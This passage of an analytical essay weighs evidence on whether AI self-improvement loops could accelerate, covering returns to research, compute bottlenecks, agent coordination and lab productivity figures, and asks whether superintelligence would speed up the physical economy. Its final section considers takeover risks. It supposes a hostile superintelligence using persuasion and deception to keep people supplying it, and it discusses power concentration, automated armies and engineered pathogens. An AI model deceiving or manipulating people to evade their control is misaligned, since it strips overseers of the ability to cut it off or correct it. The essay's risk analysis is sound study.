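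No explosion followed because people, not chips, did the research, and the number of researchers grew slowly. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problem.

Diminishing returns therefore rule out acceleration only if they are very steep. We can't infer from the chip figures how steep they are for AI software.

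### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that the thesis is a general claim, while the example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. The example also equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have done his work, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed had any design ability of their own. I think these objections defeat the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

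Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning little resistance to improvement. Thorstad accepts that developers could improve the first brain emulation, give an AI a larger library or buy it more hardware. But he sees no reason why any of these would lead all the way to superintelligence, and notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that AI might suddenly progress once general reasoning took over. Thorstad says these suggestions only restate the hope of an explosion.

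Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's numerical model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousand-fold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom justified this by supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that effort rose 18-fold and that computing capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

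Only the objection about intelligence seems to seriously weaken the case for an explosion. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit gained. Doubling the number of transistors in 2014 added about three million times as many as doubling it in 1971, so if it took 18 times the effort, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, growth in Bostrom's model would still be hyperbolic after the correction, only slower. But if intelligence rises with the logarithm of that number, as Thorstad's performance figures suggest, recalcitrance has risen 18-fold and there is no explosion.

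### Estimates of r for AI software

In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson get around this problem by asking how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, rather than measuring intelligence. They compare how fast software has become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown, usually measured by the number of researchers in the field. Most of their figures come from Epoch.

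| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and reward, per unit of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is a rough estimate. It is the ratio of two growth rates: the typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent a year. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, which is closer to today's leading AI, but even there the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

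They then adjust r upwards. Better training methods multiply the gains from other improvements, such as techniques that let a finished model run faster, and accounting for this might as much as double r. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, and counting those might double r again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. Because the figures come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

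At 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes 29 percent less time. The range runs from half of 1 to twice 1, so the estimate barely indicates whether progress would speed up or slow down. The adjustments that produced the range also rest on judgement. Eth and Davidson themselves think sustained acceleration is "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware if society doesn't intervene.

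Besides a shortage of computing power, they name two things that could push r below 1. First, each past increase in computing power let researchers try algorithms at a new scale, where easy discoveries were available. If hardware stayed fixed, researchers would lose that source of discoveries. Second, r must fall to zero as software approaches the best performance the hardware allows.

They see no reason for that limit to be just above the human level. Developers will probably train the first fully capable AI researcher with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. They add that the earlier automation comes, the less likely it is that r will already have fallen below 1.

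### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

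How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Suppose a 1 percent increase in researchers raises total research effort by a third of 1 percent, and a 1 percent increase in computing power raises it by two thirds of 1 percent. Ten times as many researchers on the same chips would then raise total effort only 2.2-fold, and an r of 2 would drop to 0.67. If thought couldn't replace experiments at all, extra researchers would add nothing.

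In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated which case is closer to the truth, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train the same test model with half the computation, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. In the example above, if the computation needed per experiment fell as quickly as the AI workforce grew, both inputs would rise together and r would return to 2. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on methods that need little computation.

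The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which gives this assumption some support. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that methods for the initial training of language models have improved by about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the best discoveries help only in very large models, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have better algorithms that they lacked the computing power to use.

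Another explanation they suggest for this pattern is that developers expected more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. A laboratory that could not buy more chips would look for such methods and might find them. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would distinguish these explanations.

### Thousands of agents on one problem

Even with enough chips, extra researchers may be hard to coordinate. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that a company with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre will find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and people have to supervise them. He says one researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects AI managers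 to have the same difficulty.

He illustrates the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share f of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

| Number of agents | Speed-up if 90% can be divided | Speed-up if 99% can be divided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 |

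If 90 percent of the work can be divided among agents, the last 9,900 agents add almost nothing. But the result is very sensitive to the share that can't be divided, and nobody knows what that share is for AI research.

A recent event counts against the strongest version of Lambert's prediction. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, exchanged 2.7 million messages, and proved that a version of the equations can break down in finite time. So 10,000 agents can work together on one problem. The case doesn't show that they achieved close to 10,000 times as much as one agent would have, and Sunehag points out that a group can outperform its members while using more total work than a single system with the same resources.

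A laboratory could also avoid part of the problem by using efficiency gains to run each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them. A faster researcher speeds up the sequential part of the work too. Experiments would still take time, so this helps most with the thinking between them.

### Friction

Lambert believes AI is already improving itself, but he expects the gains to be gradually lost, so progress over the next few years will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He gives two reasons besides the trouble with parallel work.

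One is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test by trying thousands of small changes, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model without improving one ability at the expense of others. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. During his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, there was much excitement about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

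His other reason is that people will keep control of the money. Companies won't let an AI use billions of dollars' worth of chips without supervision, so decisions will be delayed while managers disagree about what to fund. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but that the delay is significant for anyone who fears a sudden loss of control.

Burtsev's reproduction number accounts for such losses. Suppose it would be 1.5 without them. Losing 20 percent of every gain would reduce it to 1.2, which is still enough to sustain the loop, but losing 40 percent would reduce it to 0.9, and the loop would fade. Friction doesn't automatically prevent acceleration. Lambert's prediction holds only if losses are large or grow as laboratories use more agents. Losses could plausibly grow while people must check the results, because checking would become the bottleneck.

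### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine these obstacles into one number. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and chips, if the product of three factors is above 1:

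1. **The return to research.** This is r. The economists estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which makes it 1.
2. **The effect of AI capability on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this factor.
3. **The effect of software efficiency on AI capability.** Each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the scale that they use, this makes the factor 6.5.

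They therefore calculate how large the missing factor would have to be. The product exceeds 1 if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been over the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087), which makes the strength of the loop 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the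 same 16 points.

The authors conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening. They describe the calibration as very rough, and small changes to it can affect the result.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.28 |
| Productivity quadrupled, but people supply only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
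| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 1.18 |

A doubling is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. The one-third share comes from an estimate of how much of the cost of training leading models goes to researchers' salaries. Both changes weaken the loop considerably. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

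The 10-fold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers all the methods used to build a model, not only its initial training. But if software improved 10-fold a year while training compute grew four- or five-fold, the third factor implies that Epoch's index would rise by about 25 points a year, and it has actually risen by about 15. Lowering the third factor to match the actual rise brings the strength of the loop back to about 0.7.

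The other result above 1 is harder to dismiss. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and early coding assistants were probably much less useful to researchers, per point, than the agents of 2026. I therefore think the calibration is fairly good evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weak evidence about how strong it is now.

The calculation also leaves out economic feedback. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. Including this feedback would make the estimated loop stronger, though factories and power stations take longer to build than software.

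### Acceleration in narrow skills only

The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, which may not be the same as AI that is good at most work. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI could speed up its own improvement, and progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, while its ability to run a business or choose a research topic improved no faster than before. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It could still spread to other kinds of work if, for example, a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

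Even a narrow acceleration could be short. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the process that AI can't improve. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The economists expect "growth spurts" for this reason.

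A METR experiment from July 2026 shows, on a small scale, AI agents making fast early progress and then stalling. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The results come from a single run, and later models may get further. But they suggest that the agents were good at finding easy improvements and poor at finding harder ones, as both Thorstad and Lambert would expect.

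### What the laboratories report

Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that AI companies have published about their own use of AI. The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

| Company | What it reported | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview | People may misjudge their own productivity |
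| Anthropic | Engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | More code may not mean more progress |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview beat people on 64 percent of research decisions, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models | Performance on a test may not carry over to a whole project |
| OpenAI | The share of its research computing used to run coding AI grew 100-fold in six months | The starting share could have been tiny |

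These figures all suggest that AI's role in research is growing rapidly. OpenAI's figure is perhaps the strongest evidence, because the company gave up computing power that it could have used for experiments. This shows that OpenAI's managers expected the coding AI to be worth that computing power, though they may have been wrong.

METR's investigation at Anthropic found that progress had nearly doubled in speed. This is better evidence because outsiders carried out the investigation, although Anthropic controlled what they could publish. The speed-up is consistent with a simple calculation in which people supply a third of research effort and become four times as productive. Total effort then rises about 1.6-fold, which is within METR's margin of error.

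A speed-up of this size shows that the loop exists, but not that it is strong enough to sustain acceleration, because a loop with a strength of 0.5 would also produce one. Naam found that the real tasks OpenAI's systems complete have lengthened only slowly, which adds to the suspicion that the gains are concentrated in narrow skills.

Forecasters mostly thought runaway growth was unlikely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. They made these forecasts before the speed-up at Anthropic.

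### The measurement that would decide it

The most important unknown is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, with the same people and the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which a laboratory would assign similar teams to consecutive versions of a model and compare their progress. At present, a gain in research output of more than about 15 percent per point on Epoch's index would put the loop over the threshold for sustaining acceleration. Research results vary so much between teams that detecting a difference of this size would take many teams or a long time.

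To find out more cheaply whether chips are the bottleneck, the economists suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide their research budgets. Companies have released almost no data on what they spend on running AI systems that do research, so any weight given to automated labour in these calculations is a guess.

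Any test of whether the loop can sustain acceleration has to hold resources fixed. Sunehag counts a system as recursively self-improving only if each successor can make comparable further improvements with less work, including work done by machines. Improvements may come faster without meeting that standard if a company is using far more computation and each improvement takes more total work than the last.

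The speed of progress on benchmarks can't settle whether the loop is strong enough either. Burtsev shows that the effect of a loop just past the threshold is too slow to distinguish from ordinary growth, and that plenty of money and chips can produce rapid progress below the threshold.

Measuring one company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, software and departing staff. Neither could sustain a runaway alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

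Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies to all these measurements. A value above 1 describes the next improvement but is weak evidence about the hundredth. Sceptics can't rely on a low value either, since 0.56 over the past two years doesn't rule out 1.2 next year. Only repeated measurements, over several generations of models, could show whether the loop's strength was rising, falling or holding steady. But if automation cut the doubling time of AI software to a month or two, as Forethought has guessed, much of the acceleration could be over before anyone had made those measurements.

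## Whether superintelligence would speed up the physical economy

Someone can doubt that history has been accelerating and still expect superintelligence to accelerate it. Smil's finding that energy, materials and transport have mostly improved by a few percent a year has little bearing on whether superintelligence will exist. It matters much more for what superintelligence could do afterwards, because power stations, steelworks and laboratories take years to build.

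### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Better AI requires better software, better chips or more chips, and AI could eventually help with all three. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) classify intelligence explosions by how much of this work AI has to automate. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute (chips and software together) |
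|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | AI research | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Also research at chip companies | Printing a large stock of new chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full production chain | Also mining, and building and running chip factories | Building new factories (years) | 90% | 10²³-fold |

Automating more of the chain makes acceleration more likely, but the feedback loop takes longer. With the full chain automated, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so with any improvement in their design, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Scarce raw materials could cancel the gain, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The percentages leave out regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

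Davidson and colleagues expect software research to be automated first because it needs no physical work and AI companies can observe their own researchers. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice and isn't in training data. Factories come last because automating them requires advanced robots.

If the software feedback loop proves too weak to sustain acceleration, an explosion could still happen later and more slowly. In one scenario, progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as AI takes over the factories. In another, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold, then stalls until chip production catches up. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Construction times matter a great deal in the first two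 scenarios, but in the third they matter only if AI can't shorten them.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader claim. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
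2. The number of AI workers that companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. Computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold, and efficiency improves 10-fold.
3. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort will grow at something close to AI's rate. Even if training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop appears, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a five-fold increase every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
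4. A century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise only about 600-fold.

The figure of 600 allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. A simple calculation gives a similar number. A hundred years of growth at 4 percent multiplies research effort about 50-fold, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes roughly ten times as many researchers, which makes about 500-fold in total.

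Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. They add that researchers with unlimited time to think would design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

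Their point about averages has little bearing on the physical economy, because a hundred years of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself result in any new power lines. Their allowance for experiments is more important, but as in AI research, whether it is large enough depends on how far thought can replace physical work.

### Why the slowest part matters most

Economists have a standard way to model this. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy with "weak links", in which the tasks that are essential but hard to improve limit total output. Suppose the economy has two equally important halves, one that AI can speed up and one that it can't, and each strongly depends on the other. Output is then the harmonic mean of their productivities, *a* and *b*:

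output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both start at 1. The last column shows the geometric mean, √(ab), which describes halves that can replace each other more easily.

| Productivity of fast half | Productivity of slow half | Output, strong dependence | Output, weaker dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.0 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 100 |

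If the two halves of the economy depend strongly on each other, making one half 1,000 times as productive only doubles output, and a further 1,000-fold improvement in that half adds almost nothing. A ten-fold improvement in the slow half then raises output from 2 to about 20 times its original level. If the slow half instead improved by 2 percent a year, output would double once and then grow by about 2 percent a year.

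Moving workers can also relieve the bottleneck. If everyone AI displaced from the fast half took a job in the slow half, the slow half would have twice as many workers, and output would rise four-fold instead of two-fold, as in the fourth row.

The physical economy can also grow without becoming more efficient. Robots could build ten times as many turbines, for example, even if each one worked no better than today's. Most of Smil's figures measure how much each machine or field improved, so they don't show a limit on how many machines a robot workforce could build.

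Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence that improves itself without limit. If physical tasks are essential, the superintelligence must also greatly improve how they are done for output to explode. They cite Moore's law as a reason for caution, because computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War while economic growth has not accelerated. Jones makes a similar point in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) about the 100 million-fold increase in transistors on a desktop computer since the 1970s, though he thinks AI could well speed up growth.

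They don't claim that bottlenecks always prevent explosive growth. In one of their models, growth becomes infinite in finite time even though AI has automated only half the tasks in production and half in research. That model assumes the weaker kind of dependence. It also assumes that each discovery makes the next one easier, though most studies of research have found the opposite.

The two kinds of dependence have very different implications for the century in a decade. Suppose thought and experiment are equally important in research. With strong dependence, ten million times as much thought only doubles effective research effort, and a 600-fold rise would also require experiments to become 300 times as productive. With weaker dependence, the same increase in thought raises research effort about 3,000-fold without any improvement in experiments. In making a ten-fold allowance for physical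 limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect assume that thought can replace experiments fairly easily. That seems reasonable for computer science but doubtful for drug development, where researchers have to wait to see how a treatment affects patients.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs of such a change in American economic data. He defines the singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. Whether it comes depends mainly on how readily producers can replace one input with another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If information technology can readily replace labour and other inputs (an elasticity above 1), businesses spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it can't, further improvements in computers eventually stop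 affecting growth.

His six tests use data up to about 2015. "Capital" here means machines, buildings and software.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | An elasticity close to 1, possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
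| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | It was, but slowly | Positive |
| Official figures hide a boom that shows up in other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

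Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that the economy was about a century or more from the singularity. In his simulations, rapid growth becomes obvious when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 at the recent pace.

The results are good evidence that decades of cheaper computing had not set off runaway growth by 2015, but much weaker evidence about the next few decades. The data end before large language models, and extending capital's share in a straight line assumes the trend won't accelerate, which is the point in question. In his own example of an economy heading for a singularity, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the chart's range and looks ordinary for much of that time.

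Nordhaus also gives a reason the change could be abrupt. Reducing a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Data from an economy in which machines still need people may therefore be a poor guide to one in which they don't.

### The case for explosive growth

In this debate, explosive growth means growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* revived Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas, with AI workers in place of people. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 percent probability this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about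 even.

The main argument for faster growth is about returns to scale. If an economy doubles its machines and AI workers without changing its technology, output should roughly double. But the extra workers also do research, and past American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Output would then rise about 2.5-fold, so the next doubling would take less time. Growth still accelerates if scarce land or energy weakens the direct effect, as long as doubling the machines and workers directly raises output by at least 60 percent.

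Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI workers could become numerous enough to speed up growth without any research. They estimated that computing hardware equivalent to a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved and invested 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. If the brain's computing power is ten times what they assumed, the argument fails at 2023 prices, though it could hold after a decade of falling hardware prices.

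Their cost estimate leaves out robots. They mention that an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to save more than 80 percent of its output under their formula, instead of 20 percent. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production would lower the price, but cheap AI alone is clearly not enough to produce this kind of growth in manual work.

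Their third argument is that AI could cause a one-time jump in output. If AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free and all workers move to the other 10 percent, output rises 100-fold, even when tasks depend on one another as strongly as in the harmonic example. That would count as explosive growth if it happened within about 17 years. If AI could do only 75 percent of tasks and the dependence were stronger still, output would rise eight-fold, and a slow transition could easily keep growth below 30 percent a year.

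### Regulation, construction and natural limits

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect the economic and military rewards to be so large that controls on AI would work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point to Britain's attempts, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government eventually repealed them.

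This is a good argument that the technology would spread, but a weaker one that anybody could build with it quickly. Planning permission, environmental reviews and drug trials already slow the physical economy, even without a ban on AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part if the intelligence explosion needs the full production chain.

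On construction, Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years, so explosive growth requires only twice China's best rate. This comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because China was mostly installing technology that other countries had already developed. An economy that grew by inventing things would also have to wait for tests and prototypes.

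Limited natural resources seem a weaker objection. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, humanity's energy production equals about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could grow 100-fold and still equal only 1 percent of that sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu write that built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Limits on energy and land would eventually stop exponential growth, but probably not before output had become many times larger.

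Explosive growth therefore looks plausible once robots can do nearly all physical work, including making more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think factories and robots could then double their output every few years or even months. Until then, people would still have to do the building, and growth of 30 percent a year seems unlikely even if AI is better than them at research.

### Power lines and software releases

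The AI industry already depends on construction. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency reported that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It estimated that such problems put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk of delay. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, its recent pace, it would double twelve times in the four years it takes to build the quickest of these lines.

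Companies can pay to avoid some of the delay. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines on site while it waited for more power from the grid. But turbine factories also have limited capacity, so not every company can do this at once.

Bottlenecks also appear in work that is entirely digital. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The harmonic formula gives roughly this increase in releases if coding is a little over a third of the work of releasing software and the rest goes no faster. Some of the extra code may also have had little value.

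*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade, with the smallest gains in industries that rely on manual work. An extra 0.9 points would be a large improvement for an economy that normally grows by about 2 percent a year, but it is far from explosive. The estimate is for AI that helps with particular tasks, so it doesn't conflict with a forecast about machines that can do every job.

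### Danger without rapid growth

In the two-halves example, AI could be 1,000 times as productive as people at half of all work while the economy only doubled. If that half included planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, whoever controlled the AI could still overpower everyone else. Economic output is the total value of everything people buy, but one or two abilities may decide a conflict. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or about 1 percent of one year's American output. It changed the balance of military power without visibly affecting economic growth.

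Some weapons need very little industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss engineered pathogens, which spread by themselves, and insect-sized armed drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth. They also worry about automated armies and police, because dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with machines that follow every order would no longer need those people.

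A software-only explosion would change the physical economy least at first, but Davidson and colleagues think it could concentrate power the most. It needs only existing chips and good algorithms, so one country or even one company might pull far ahead. An explosion that needed new factories would involve miners, builders, power companies and chip makers in many countries, who would all have some influence over it.

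Physical bottlenecks would restrain a hostile superintelligence too. It would need electricity and replacement chips, and as long as people ran the power stations and factories, they could in principle cut off its supplies. But if it were much better than people at persuasion and deception, it might get them to keep working for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even if nothing goes wrong, AI will manage the human workers who build the first capable robots.

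The speed of events could be dangerous even if people stayed in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American leaders had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

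Slow growth would also be a poor sign of safety. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out that AI could transform large parts of the economy while total growth stayed modest. Nordhaus hoped that tracking his tests would give people time to prepare, but the tests measure the whole economy, and a software explosion could begin inside a few data centres.
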